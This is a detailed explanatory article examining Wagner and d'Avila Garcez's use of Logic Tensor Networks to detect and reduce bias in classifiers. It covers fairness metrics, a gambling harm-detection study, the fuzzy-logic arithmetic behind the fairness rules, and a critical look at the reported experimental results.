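# Artur d'Avila Garcez on neurosymbolic methods for fairness and bias reduction

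## The claim and the problem it addresses

Neurosymbolic AI, also spelled "neural-symbolic" in many papers, combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic logic, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. One application is fairness, where these methods are used to find out whether a trained network treats groups of people unequally and to change the network if it does. Artur d'Avila Garcez, a professor of computer science at City St George's, University of London, has worked on joining logic to neural networks since the late 1990s and edits the journal *Neurosymbolic AI*. Benedikt Wagner earned a doctorate at the same university with the thesis *Reasoning about what has been learned* (2022).

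Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) presented their main statement on fairness, *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, at a symposium in March of that year. They say that explanation methods alone "could identify but not fix fairness issues", but can improve fairness when combined with logical rules. They use the Logic Tensor Network, a framework that turns logical formulas into functions on which a neural network can train. Querying a trained network with a rule gives a number for how far the network complies, and including the rule in the training objective pushes the network towards compliance. They report that the approach satisfied fairness metrics and kept state-of-the-art accuracy on three real-world data sets, about income, credit risk and reoffending.

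An explanation method works out which inputs drive a model's output. SHAP, the one in Wagner's experiments, divides the output among the input features, so a lender can see, for example, that late payments account for most of the difference between men's and women's scores. Knowing which inputs account for the disparity doesn't change the model. *Accountability in AI* (2021), a paper on gambling by Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, including d'Avila Garcez, offers a similar example. The team plotted how a model's estimate of a player's risk of harm changed with the share of play that took place at night. The estimate fell for people who gambled almost exclusively at night, and industry experts doubted that this was right. The team considers it a great benefit of such curves that people without AI expertise can intervene in them to change an undesirable trend. However, they didn't change the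 model to address this blind spot. They advised gambling operators to watch their most intense players separately and left adjusting the model as a possible future step.

The claim is fairly narrow, because by 2021 researchers already had several ways to train a classifier under a fairness constraint without an explanation method. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez add a link between diagnosing unfairness and correcting it, in a language that a person can read.

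### How a model acquires bias

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels in the training data. If those labels record past decisions that disadvantaged women, the model reproduces the disadvantage because doing so lowers the training error. The inputs can also bias the model when a feature measures one group less accurately than another. A group with few examples contributes little to the total error, so the model may fit that group's patterns poorly.

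Deleting the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not depend) may not remove bias, because other inputs may carry the same information. *Lessons Learned from Problem Gambling Classification*, by Percy, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, includes the example of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that used patients' health costs to estimate their medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need even though race was not among its inputs.

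Deleting the attribute also makes bias harder to detect. Goldman Sachs, which ran the Apple Card, chose not to collect data on gender. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation in November 2019, after reports that men and women with similar finances had received different credit limits. The regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but a lender with no record of gender cannot easily check such a complaint itself.

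### The gambling study

d'Avila Garcez had tested a gender-blind system before the work with Wagner. The other three members of the team, Chris Percy, Simo Dragicevic and Sanjoy Sarkar, worked at Playtech, a company that supplies software to online gambling operators, including models that flag players at risk of harm. The team presented the study in November 2020, and it belongs to the proceedings that Purohit, Seneviratne and Ahmad edited (2021).

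The data covered 4,340 players at an operator focused on slot machines and 18,275 at one focused on bingo. For each operator, the team trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict self-exclusion from about 40 measures of betting behaviour. Self-exclusion means that a player voluntarily barred themselves from the site, and it served as a rough proxy for harm. The models did not use gender as an input, but about half of the players had volunteered it at sign-up, so the team could examine the models by gender afterwards.

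To test whether the other inputs revealed players' gender, Percy and colleagues trained a second random forest with the same settings and inputs to predict gender instead of self-exclusion. If a model trained to predict gender cannot do so from these inputs, a model trained to predict self-exclusion is unlikely to be exploiting it. The second model misclassified 52.05% of players at the slots operator and 46.37% at the bingo operator, while answering "unspecified" every time would have misclassified about 53.2% and 46.9%. The team concludes that indirect identification of gender was near zero.

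This test is weaker than it looks, because "unspecified" is not a gender. If the bingo players who declined to answer were men and women in the same proportions as those who answered, 53% of the men and 53% of the women would be labelled "unspecified". A model that could distinguish men from women perfectly would still do best by predicting "unspecified" for everybody. The paper's regressions give somewhat better support. The inputs that correlated significantly with declared gender explained at most 1.1% of its variation at the bingo operator and 2.2% at the slots operator, though linear regression misses the non-linear patterns that a random forest can use.

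Even if gender did not leak in through other inputs, withholding it from the models did not ensure equal performance. The team compared true positive rates, the share of actual self-excluders each model flagged, and set a tolerance of two percentage points. The slots model met it, flagging 67.0% of the women and 65.3% of the men. The bingo model flagged 53.7% of the women and 46.5% of the men, a gap of 7.2 points. Scarcity of examples alone does not seem to explain this gap. Declared men made up just 10.4% of the bingo players, but women were the smaller declared group at the slots operator, and the model there did slightly better on them.

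The team tried two ways to narrow the gap in the bingo model. Adding gender back to the inputs narrowed it to 4.9 points, but the model found no more men than before and got worse at finding women. The team also trained separate models on men, women and players of unspecified gender, ran every player through all three, and flagged anyone whom at least one model flagged. This cut the gap to 4.0 points, and the operator needs gender data only for training. Lowering the original model's threshold until it caught as many men as the separate models did would have left a gap of 7.3 points, so the separate models narrowed the gap more than a threshold change alone would have.

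| Bingo operator | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Self-excluders caught, gender-blind model | 53.7% | 46.5% |
| Self-excluders caught, three models combined | 58.7% | 54.7% |
| Other players wrongly flagged, gender-blind model | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Other players wrongly flagged, three models combined | 4.7% | 8.1% |

The 58.7% is calculated from the men's rate and the reported gap. False alarms among men more than quadrupled. The data included about 1,900 declared men, some 355 of them self-excluders. The repair caught roughly 30 more of the self-excluders and wrongly flagged roughly 95 more of the other men. It narrowed the gap in detection but widened the gap in false alarms from 1.4 points to 3.4. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy and colleagues describe the same result as a 44% reduction in disparity with a small loss in overall accuracy, which is true but flattering. A wrongly flagged player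 may only get a message about safer gambling, so the extra false alarms may well be worth accepting. The team left that judgement to the industry's stakeholders and warned that the same repair would have increased the disparity at the slots operator.

This study is useful here for the problem it describes. A model can ignore gender, show little sign of inferring it, and still serve one gender worse. The study uses no logical rules, and its models are not neural networks.

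### Measuring fairness

The gambling study compared how often the models were right about each gender. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use two measures that depend only on the decisions, not on whether they were correct.

Demographic parity is the condition that the rate of positive decisions is the same in every group. In symbols, with $h(X)$ for the model's decision on a person with features $X$, and $A$ for the protected attribute,

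$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=1) \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions divided by the advantaged group's. A common rule of thumb, the "80% rule", sets 0.8 as the minimum.

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which fails the rule; the bank would have to approve 48 women to pass. The gap between the groups is 0.18. Wagner defines the departure from demographic parity as the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. The bank approves 102 of 200 applicants overall, or 0.51, so the women's gap is 0.09 by this measure. A reader comparing results across papers has to know which gap each paper reports. Wagner's measure also depends on the groups' relative sizes. With 900 men and 100 women and the same approval rates, the overall rate rises to 0.582,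 the women's gap grows to 0.162 and the men's shrinks to 0.018, while the ratio stays at 0.70.

These measures can conflict with others when the groups differ in their true rates. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people. Its true positive rate is 100% for both groups, but it violates demographic parity because the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.70. To reach parity with the same total number of approvals, the bank must approve 51 of each group, turning away nine men who would have repaid and lending to nine women who will default. The true positive rate is then 85% for men and 100% for women. A better model cannot remove this conflict, because it results from the groups' different repayment rates. The recorded rates may themselves be a product of past discrimination, which is the usual argument for demanding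 parity anyway.

Logic can express a fairness requirement precisely, but somebody has to choose the requirement first. Wagner acknowledges in the thesis that definitions of fairness rest on value judgements and can be mutually incompatible. He uses demographic parity and disparate impact to allow comparison with earlier methods, and does not argue that they are the right measures for lending or for predicting reoffending. The choice is also open in gambling. Murch, Kairouz and French (2025) built three harm-detection models on data from a provincially owned Canadian gambling site, each for a different concept of fairness: leaving out the protected attribute, equal classification performance across groups, and calibration, which means that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group.

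### The neurosymbolic cycle

The procedure behind the 2021 claim is a loop that d'Avila Garcez calls the neurosymbolic cycle. The developer trains a network on data, then extracts knowledge from it in symbolic form, for example by checking how far it complies with a given formula. A person or a reasoning program examines the result. The developer then adds or revises a rule to address whatever is wrong or missing and retrains the network under that rule, and the cycle repeats.

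*Neurosymbolic AI Contributions to Metalearning* (d'Avila Garcez, 2023), the slides for a September 2023 talk, illustrates the steps with an example unrelated to fairness. A network has learned that horses with stripes are zebras, so it classifies the quagga, an extinct striped animal absent from its data, as a zebra. The developer discovers this by querying the network, adds a formula that places the quagga in the horse family, and trains the network further. The slides list "Stopping criteria?" and state that the whole approach requires a human in the loop. Both points matter for fairness, where that person decides which disparities count as errors and when the network has become fair enough.

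### d'Avila Garcez's public position

D'Avila Garcez has varied in emphasis on how much the cycle can achieve by itself. *Accountability in AI*, from October 2021, treats technical work on bias as a small part of an "accountability ecosystem" of company boards, auditors, customers, campaigners, journalists and regulators. It turns the gambling study into a six-step audit: choose which algorithms to examine, choose the categories of bias, define a metric and a tolerance, measure, decide on a remedy in view of its costs, and monitor the outcome. Percy and colleagues see the audit's main benefit as allowing outsiders to inspect and dispute each step, for instance by demanding a stricter tolerance or another metric.

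The abstract of *Neurosymbolic Computing for Accountability in AI*, a seminar talk d'Avila Garcez gave at DaSCI, a Spanish research institute, is similarly modest. It concludes that knowledge extraction is an important tool but "only one of many elements" that fairness and accountability require. The talk dates from before August 2024, since his university was still called City, University of London.

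D'Avila Garcez makes bolder claims in his 2025 articles. In a piece for *The Conversation*, which Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, republished in June 2025, he writes that neurosymbolic AI is fairer because developers can make it follow rules fixed in advance, such as that the outcome of a decision "must not depend on a person's race or gender". He ends by suggesting that well-designed technology could offer an alternative to regulation, since the checks would be part of the architecture and perhaps standard across the industry. His example of a rule is ambiguous. Read literally, the gender-blind bingo model already obeyed it, since gender was not among its inputs, yet the model missed more than half of the men who had excluded themselves. Rules requiring equal approval rates or equal detection rates would differ from this one and from each other.

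d'Avila Garcez (2025) repeats the suggestion about regulation, but qualifies it, in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, an opinion article for the *Journal of Applied Logics*. The alternative is now technology "as part of an adequate AI accountability ecosystem", an idea the article credits to *Accountability in AI*. That is a generous reading of the earlier paper, which concluded that regulation works best in combination with audits, accreditation and public pressure. d'Avila Garcez expects fairness to come from "imposing requirements specified in logic", but doubts that technology alone could stop misinformation on a large scale. The qualified version is easier to defend because, although a rule inside a network can enforce a standard of fairness, people outside the company still have no say in what the standard should be and cannot confirm that the rule is there.

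D'Avila Garcez discusses the technical obstacles most candidly in an article in *Neurosymbolic AI* dated 19 December 2025. He calls extracting knowledge with a precise meaning "the main bottleneck" in applying the cycle at scale, and the task is daunting, perhaps impossible, for networks as large as today's language models. He proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training, but offers no guarantee that repeated cycles will bring the network closer to the truth about the world. The bottleneck is less severe for fairness than for the wider programme, because a person can write the fairness rule beforehand and check how far the network complies, without having to discover an unknown rule inside it.

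## How a fairness rule is written, queried and trained into a network

A network outputs numbers, so checking it against a written rule requires a way to calculate the rule's truth from those numbers. Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced the Logic Tensor Network (LTN) for this in 2016, and *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework in full. Wagner's thesis sets out the fairness rules and training procedure that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use.

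### From formula to number

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default. The predicate $D$ stands for "defaults on credit", so $D(x)$ states that applicant $x$ defaults. In ordinary logic, this statement is either true or false. In an LTN, its truth value is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes from the data on applicant $x$. The grounding is the link from the symbol $D$ to the network and from $x$ to a row of data.

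The logical connectives become arithmetic. For two truth values $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{not } a = 1-a, \qquad a \text{ and } b = ab, \qquad \text{if } a \text{ then } b = 1-a+ab.$$

These formulas agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1, and they give degrees of truth for values in between. If $D(x)=0.9$ and $D(y)=0.4$, "both default" has the value 0.36, and "if $x$ defaults, then $y$ defaults" has the value $1-0.9+0.36=0.46$. The formulas are differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would change a rule's degree of truth.

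Other operators also agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1. Badreddine and colleagues prefer this set because, with many of the alternatives, the gradients that guide training vanish, explode or reach only one of the two inputs. Wagner uses this set by default. Greco and colleagues later found that the choice of operators matters for fairness.

"For all" needs a way to combine many truth values into one. An LTN measures how far each value falls short of 1 and takes a generalised mean of the shortfalls:

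$$\text{for all } x,\ \phi(x) \;=\; 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-x_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the truth values of the formula $\phi$ for $n$ people, and the developer chooses $p$. If the values for four people are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result at $p=1$ is their ordinary average, 0.75. At $p=5$ it is about 0.47, and as $p$ grows it approaches the lowest value, 0.3. A higher $p$ also concentrates training on the exceptions. At $p=1$ all four people influence the weights equally, but at $p=5$ the gradient for the person at 0.3 is 2,401 times as large as for each person at 0.9. Wagner set $p$ to 5 for the real-world data and found that higher values could make the calculation fail in the graphics card's low-precision arithmetic.

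The result is the rule's satisfaction level. Training then searches for the weights that make the whole knowledge base, the set of rules the developer has chosen, as true as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \operatorname{SatAgg}_{\phi \in K}\ \mathcal{G}_\theta(\phi)$$

In this expression $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $K$ for the knowledge base and $\mathcal{G}_\theta(\phi)$ for the satisfaction level of rule $\phi$ under those weights. SatAgg is another mean, which combines the levels of all the rules into one. Training minimises 1 minus this combined level.

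### The label rules and the fairness rules

Even the training labels enter as rules. If $T_D$ is the set of past customers who defaulted and $T_N$ the set of those who did not, the knowledge base begins with

$$\forall x \in T_D:\ D(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x \in T_N:\ \neg D(x).$$

With these two rules alone, training an LTN amounts to ordinary supervised learning. At $p=2$, for example, each rule's satisfaction level is 1 minus the root-mean-square error on the customers the rule covers.

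For fairness, Wagner divides the women into five groups of equal size, $RF_1$ to $RF_5$, and the men into five more, $RM_1$ to $RM_5$. The knowledge base then gains five rules, one for each $i$ from 1 to 5:

$$\forall x \in RF_i,\ y \in RM_i:\ D(x) \leftrightarrow D(y)$$

The double arrow means "if and only if". Each rule requires that a woman and a man from corresponding groups receive the same prediction.

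Training may reduce how well one rule is satisfied in order to improve another. Suppose both label rules stand at 0.9 and all five fairness rules at 0.5, and further training could move them to 0.8 and 0.6. A plain average over the seven rules would rise from 0.61 to 0.66, so training would favor the change. If the two groups of rules each count for half, the average stays at 0.70 and the change brings no gain. The thesis proposes such group weights, equal by default, so that the importance of the data doesn't depend on how many general rules the developer writes. The weights therefore affect how much accuracy the bank gives up for fairness, but they don't appear in the fairness rules themselves.

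These rules use gender only to sort people into groups. The network doesn't need it as an input, and Wagner points out that customers of the finished system don't have to disclose it. The bank still needs to know the gender of the people in its training data, as the gambling operators did for their separate models.

### Who counts as comparable

The fairness rules compare women only with men in the corresponding group, so their effect depends on how the developer forms the groups. Wagner forms them in two ways.

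In a synthetic credit data set, the program that generates the customers also gives each one a true quality score, the product of four hidden factors: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. Wagner ranks women and men separately by this score and divides each ranking into fifths. Separate rankings are harmless here because the program makes quality independent of gender, so the best fifth of the women is about as good as the best fifth of the men. The rules then express the principle, which the thesis takes from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, that similar people should be treated similarly. A real bank has no such score, and Wagner concedes that an ideal measure of similarity may not be achievable in practice.

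On real data, Wagner uses the network's own output instead. The developer first trains the network on the label rules alone and records $D(x)$ for everyone in the training set, then divides the women's and men's outputs separately into fifths. This matches the 20% of women with the highest predicted risk to the corresponding 20% of men, even if the two groups' predicted risks are far apart.

Because the fifths are matched by rank, the five rules together require demographic parity, whatever the true default rates are. Each fifth makes up the same share of its gender, so if men and women have equal rates of predicted default within every matched pair, their overall rates are equal too. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women would repay, so a perfectly accurate network predicts default for 40 men and 58 women. The two riskiest fifths of each gender all default and the two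 safest all repay, so four of the five rules hold. In the middle fifth, 18 of the 20 women default and none of the 20 men do, so the network can satisfy the fifth rule only by making wrong predictions for some of these people.

The formula looks the same under both ways of matching. Read plainly, it means that comparable people should be treated alike, but on real data two people count as comparable when they have the same rank within their own genders.

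An LTN can also compare people of equal risk directly, by means of a guarded quantifier, which limits "for all" to the cases that meet a condition. With $x$ ranging over women and $y$ over men, the rule becomes

$$\forall x,y:\ \mathrm{Risk}(x)=\mathrm{Risk}(y)\ \bigl(D(x)\leftrightarrow D(y)\bigr).$$

The calculation leaves out every pair with unequal risk. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) instead write the condition as an implication: if the risks are equal, the outcomes must match. In ordinary logic the two versions are equivalent, but in an LTN they are not, because an implication with a false condition counts as fully true. In a three-case example from Badreddine and colleagues, the implication scores 0.83 and the guarded version 0.75. The inflation can be much larger for fairness. If each gender is spread evenly over five risk bands, four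 out of five pairs have unequal risk and score 1. The overall score at $p=1$ would then be 0.9 even if the matched pairs averaged only 0.5.

Either version needs a source for the risk figure. If the figure is the network's own output on a common scale, two people of equal risk have the same $D$ by definition, so comparing them cannot reveal any difference in treatment. If the figure is the rank within each gender, the rule again pushes towards parity. To test whether the bank treats equally creditworthy people alike, the developer needs an unbiased measure of risk that doesn't come from the network.

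### Querying and retraining

Wagner's thesis sets out the whole procedure as an algorithm for applying the neurosymbolic cycle:

1. Train the network to satisfy the initial knowledge base, which for the fairness experiments contains only the label rules.
2. Query the trained network by calculating the satisfaction level of each formula the user is interested in.
3. Add every formula that scores below a threshold $t$, which the user sets between 0 and 1, to the new knowledge.
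4. Apply an explanation method, here SHAP, and inspect the network's outputs. If they have a property the user doesn't want, add a rule against it.
5. Merge the new rules into the knowledge base and continue training from the saved weights.

The cycle repeats from step 2 until the user decides to stop. A query takes little computation because it doesn't change the network. The program runs the data for the relevant people through the network and combines the outputs using the arithmetic above. Later training starts from the saved weights, so the network keeps what it has learned, and it continues to reward accuracy because the label rules stay in the knowledge base.

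Step 3 works as intended only if the user queries formulas that ought to be true. "Every woman defaults" would also score below the threshold, and the algorithm, taken literally, would add it to the training objective.

Step 4 matters more for the claim that logic links the diagnosis of unfairness to its correction. A SHAP chart may show that reported income affects women's and men's predictions differently, but nothing in the algorithm turns this finding into a formula. The person running the cycle has to make that link. The five fairness rules don't mention income, and a developer could write them without seeing the chart. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, observe that SHAP "plays no active role" in the 2021 method, since it only isolates imbalances and later helps to check whether the rules have reduced them.

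### What a partial score means

The user relies on the satisfaction level at two points, to decide whether a network is unfair and to steer its retraining. A short calculation with the thesis's default operators shows that the level is a poor guide to the gap between two groups. "If and only if" is a pair of implications joined by "and", so for $a=D(x)$ and $b=D(y)$ its value is

$$(1-a+ab)(1-b+ab).$$

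This equals 1 only if both outputs are 1 or both are 0. Because the rule covers every combination of a woman and a man from the matched groups, full satisfaction requires the network to give everyone in both groups the same answer with complete certainty. That does imply parity within the pair of groups. Below full satisfaction, a higher score need not mean a smaller gap:

| $D(x)$ | $D(y)$ | Gap | Score, default operators | Score, Łukasiewicz operators |
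|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Two people with identical outputs of 0.3 score lower than two with outputs of 0.3 and 0, because the default operators reward confidence as well as agreement. The score can also hide a difference in decisions. If the bank rejects everyone above 0.5, the two applicants in the last row receive opposite decisions, yet they score almost the same as two applicants at exactly 0.5.

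The problem remains if every output is a clear yes or no. Suppose a matched pair of groups has ten women and ten men. If the network predicts default for three of each, the rates are equal and 58 of the 100 possible pairs agree, made up of 9 in which both default and 49 in which neither does. If it predicts default for three women and no men, 70 pairs agree, so the unequal result scores higher for every value of $p$. In general, the rule pushes each group towards the majority outcome of the other. If fewer than half of the men in a group are predicted to default, the score rises whenever the network changes another woman's prediction from default to no default, even if the women's rate is already below the men's.

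A low score is therefore weak evidence of unfairness, although Wagner treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that a model is unfair. If the network predicts default for half of the women and half of the men in a matched pair, there is perfect parity, yet the rule scores 0.50 at $p=1$ and about 0.13 at $p=5$.

The method can still work despite these flaws. In the riskiest fifth, most people of both genders may be likely to default, and in the safest fifth very few, so pushing each group towards the other's majority also brings the two groups closer together. The flaws matter most in the middle fifths, where outcomes are mixed and many of the disputed decisions fall. The developer therefore has to measure approval rates directly, as Wagner does with demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio.

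The Łukasiewicz operators, which the thesis lists among the alternatives, would tie the score more closely to the gap between the two outputs. They define "and" as $\max(a+b-1,0)$ and "if $a$ then $b$" as $\min(1-a+b,1)$, so "if and only if" equals 1 minus the gap, as the table shows. Comparing every woman to every man would still be a problem, because two groups with equal rates but mixed outcomes would contain many pairs with different outcomes.

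Comparing people one to one would address that. Heilmann and colleagues use the same "if and only if" form, but match each person to an estimate of what their data would have been with a different gender or race. With yes-or-no predictions and $p=1$, the satisfaction level is the share of people who get the same prediction in both versions. They warn that a level below 1 is harder to interpret when the model outputs a continuous score, because many small differences and one very large difference can produce the same number.

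### Why a soft constraint gives no guarantee

A fairness rule in an LTN is a soft constraint, so the network can violate it, but doing so lowers satisfaction. The label rules often make some violation unavoidable. If a matched pair of groups contains both people who defaulted and people who repaid, the label rules require different outputs for them, while the fairness rule requires the same output for all of them. No set of weights can fully satisfy both, so training reaches a compromise. It stops after a set number of rounds, even if a better compromise exists.

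The rule also covers only the people in the data. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez note that "for all" in an LTN ranges over the available examples, whereas in logic it can range over an infinite set. A network that treats past applicants equally may not do so for future ones. The developer can query the same rule on people held back from training to estimate how well the network will follow it for new people, but this does not prove that it will.

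Popoola and Sheppard (2026) are more optimistic. Their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes LTNs as a way to encode fairness. It claims that logical constraints in neurosymbolic methods are "satisfied by design", which gives stronger guarantees than regularisation, where a penalty is added to the training objective. This is wrong for LTNs, and Wagner's thesis itself describes the fairness rules as a form of regularisation. Popoola and Sheppard may have confused LTNs with Logical Neural Networks, since the reference they give for LTNs is a 2020 paper by Riegel and colleagues on the latter.

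Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast Logical Neural Networks with Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs). In a Logical Neural Network, each neuron represents a logical connective and its weights must be consistent with that connective's truth table, so by their account the network guarantees that the constraints hold. They found no one who had used one to reduce bias. An LTN, they write, "can not guarantee" full satisfaction, and it suits cases where approximate fairness is enough and the rule need not hold for every individual.

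Kestel and Kern also point out that an LTN uses symbolic rules during training but that a black-box network makes the decisions. The finished network contains only weights that the rule influenced, so an auditor has to test it on suitable data to check whether it complies with the rule.

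## What Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's experiments found

In their 2021 work, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tested the fairness rules first on simulated credit data and then on three public data sets. Wagner's thesis describes both experiments in full. A 2024 paper on alignment restates the fairness results without adding new ones, and applies the same querying and retraining to an image classifier.

### Simulated credit data

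The first experiment borrows a lending example from the developers of SHAP. It uses the synthetic data set, with 5,000 women and 5,000 men. A customer's true quality determines the label and is the product of four hidden factors. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so a single low factor makes the product low. A customer with 0.9 on every factor scores 0.66, but lowering one factor to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.15.

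The network receives only four records that reflect these factors: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Wagner introduces the bias by distorting how women's factors turn into records, and describes the result as "an under-reporting of errors for women". Read literally, this means that the records omit some of the women's mistakes, such as late payments, so a woman looks like a safer customer than a man of the same quality. The fairness rules are symmetrical, so the repair is the same whichever gender the distortion helps.

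Wagner trained a small network on the labels alone for 1,000 rounds and used SHAP to break down the gap between the genders' average predictions. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that feature changes a prediction. Each person's values add up to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction. A feature's share of the gap is therefore its average value for women minus its average value for men. If the average predicted risk were 0.22 for women and 0.30 for men, late payments might account for 0.07 of the 0.08 difference and the other records for 0.01.

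Wagner then added the five rules that match women and men of similar true quality, and trained the network further. The disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. This figure, labelled "Disparity Impact" in the thesis, appears to be the difference between the two genders' average outputs, which is the quantity that SHAP divides among the features. It cannot be the disparate impact ratio, for which 1 is fair and a value below 0.001 would mean that one gender almost never received the positive outcome.

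The rules removed almost all of the disparity, but the conditions were easy because true quality doesn't depend on gender in this data, so equal treatment doesn't conflict with accurate prediction. Wagner also doesn't report the retrained network's accuracy, and a network that gave everyone the same output would also have zero disparity. Some loss of accuracy is likely, because a network without gender among its inputs can't correct only the women's records. It can only rely less on the distorted records for everyone, though they still contain useful information about the men.

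### Three public data sets

The second experiment follows a set-up from an earlier method. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*, presented a "fair neural network classifier" and tested it on data sets that fairness researchers commonly use. Wagner chose three of them:

| Data set | Prediction | Protected attribute | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 45,222 |
| German credit | Credit risk | Gender | 1,000 |
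| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | 6,172 |

Wagner first trained a network on the labels alone. On every data set, the disparate impact ratio was at most 0.4, so the advantaged group received positive predictions at least two and a half times as often. The demographic parity gap was at least 0.03, and the fairness rules had satisfaction levels below 0.5. Wagner then grouped people by the network's own outputs, added the five rules and continued training. The thesis reports that the retrained networks met both of Manisha and Gujar's limits, a ratio of at least 0.8 and a parity gap of at most 0.01, but not by how much.

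The ratio may have been easy to meet on two of the data sets. In *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023) list ratios of 0.805 for COMPAS and 0.907 for German credit before adding any fairness rule, and both already pass. Their COMPAS sample was somewhat larger, but that hardly explains the gap between 0.805 and 0.4.

The parity limit of 0.01 is less strict than it looks, because Wagner measures parity against the overall rate, which allows a gap of 0.02 between two groups of equal size. Manisha and Gujar define parity the same way, but their training formula uses the gap between the groups. It also averages predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. A network that gave every woman 0.495 and every man 0.505 would just meet the limit under this formula, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it would reject all of one gender and accept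 all of the other.

### The accuracy gain over FNNC

FNNC puts the fairness gap itself into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda}\ \text{prediction error}+\lambda\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\varepsilon$ for the largest gap the developer will tolerate and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty. Each round of training adjusts the weights to lower the total and then adjusts $\lambda$ to raise it, so the penalty keeps growing while the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. An LTN instead trains to satisfy rules. How well a rule is satisfied is only loosely related to the gap, and the balance between rules stays where the developer set it.

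Wagner nevertheless reports an average accuracy 7.1% higher than FNNC's, with smaller networks and less tuning. It is unclear whether the 7.1% is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase. If FNNC's accuracy were 80%, for example, Wagner's would be 87.1% in the first case and 85.7% in the second. The average is hard to reconstruct because the thesis shows the accuracy for each data set only in a chart, and Manisha and Gujar present most of theirs that way too.

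The clearest accuracy figure Manisha and Gujar give is 85% on Adult, which doesn't fit the error rates beside it. The network had to satisfy equalised odds, which requires each kind of error to be equally common in both groups. They report false positive rates of 12.3% for women and 11.3% for men, and false negative rates of 8.0% and 8.1%. On the usual definitions, a model's overall error rate lies between its false positive and false negative rates, so the accuracy should be at least 87.7%. Their formulas divide each kind of error by the whole group, instead of by the people who could be misclassified that way, which may explain the mismatch.

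If FNNC also scored about 85% on Adult under the parity limit, matching the average gain on that dataset would require an accuracy of over 90%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from German credit and COMPAS. German credit has only 1,000 records, so an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points from sample size alone.

Wagner took FNNC's results from Manisha and Gujar's paper and did not rerun the method. Manisha and Gujar had done the same with the methods they compared against FNNC. Differences in how each team cleaned the data, split it or tuned the networks could account for part of the gain. Greco and colleagues also used an LTN with a fairness rule, and it scored below FNNC on Adult.

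Wagner's chart includes FNNC, a naive Bayes method and the LTN with fairness rules, but it omits a more important comparison, the same LTN without those rules. That result would have shown how much the rules reduced accuracy and whether the network already outperformed FNNC without them. Manisha and Gujar made this comparison for their method and found that accuracy fell further on data sets with more bias. The claim that LTN maintains state-of-the-art accuracy therefore rests on final scores, with no measurement of the rules' effect.

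### The naive Bayes comparison

The other competitor comes from Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*. A naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of an outcome by assuming that the features are independent of each other once the outcome is known. Choi's team looks for cases in which revealing a sensitive attribute changes the chance of a good decision by more than a threshold $\delta$:

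$$|P(d\mid x,y)-P(d\mid y)|>\delta$$

In this formula, $d$ is the favorable decision, $x$ is the sensitive information and $y$ is any other information given to the classifier about the person. Suppose the classifier gives an employed applicant a 60% chance of a loan, but 45% when its input also includes that she is a woman. The difference of 15 percentage points exceeds $\delta=0.1$, so this is a discrimination pattern. A fair classifier must have no such patterns for any combination of known and unknown features.

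Choi and colleagues' accuracies are hard to compare with Wagner's because they used 48,834 COMPAS records, about eight times as many as Wagner. They report 87.9% on COMPAS, 82.7% on Adult and 69.6% on German credit. Wagner concedes in the thesis that the comparison is not straightforward, but says the LTN outperformed other state-of-the-art methods on all three data sets. If those methods include naive Bayes, the LTN must have exceeded 87.9% on COMPAS. Greco and colleagues' LTN reached 64% on a COMPAS sample much closer in size to Wagner's, so either the prediction tasks differ greatly or Wagner's claim covers FNNC alone.

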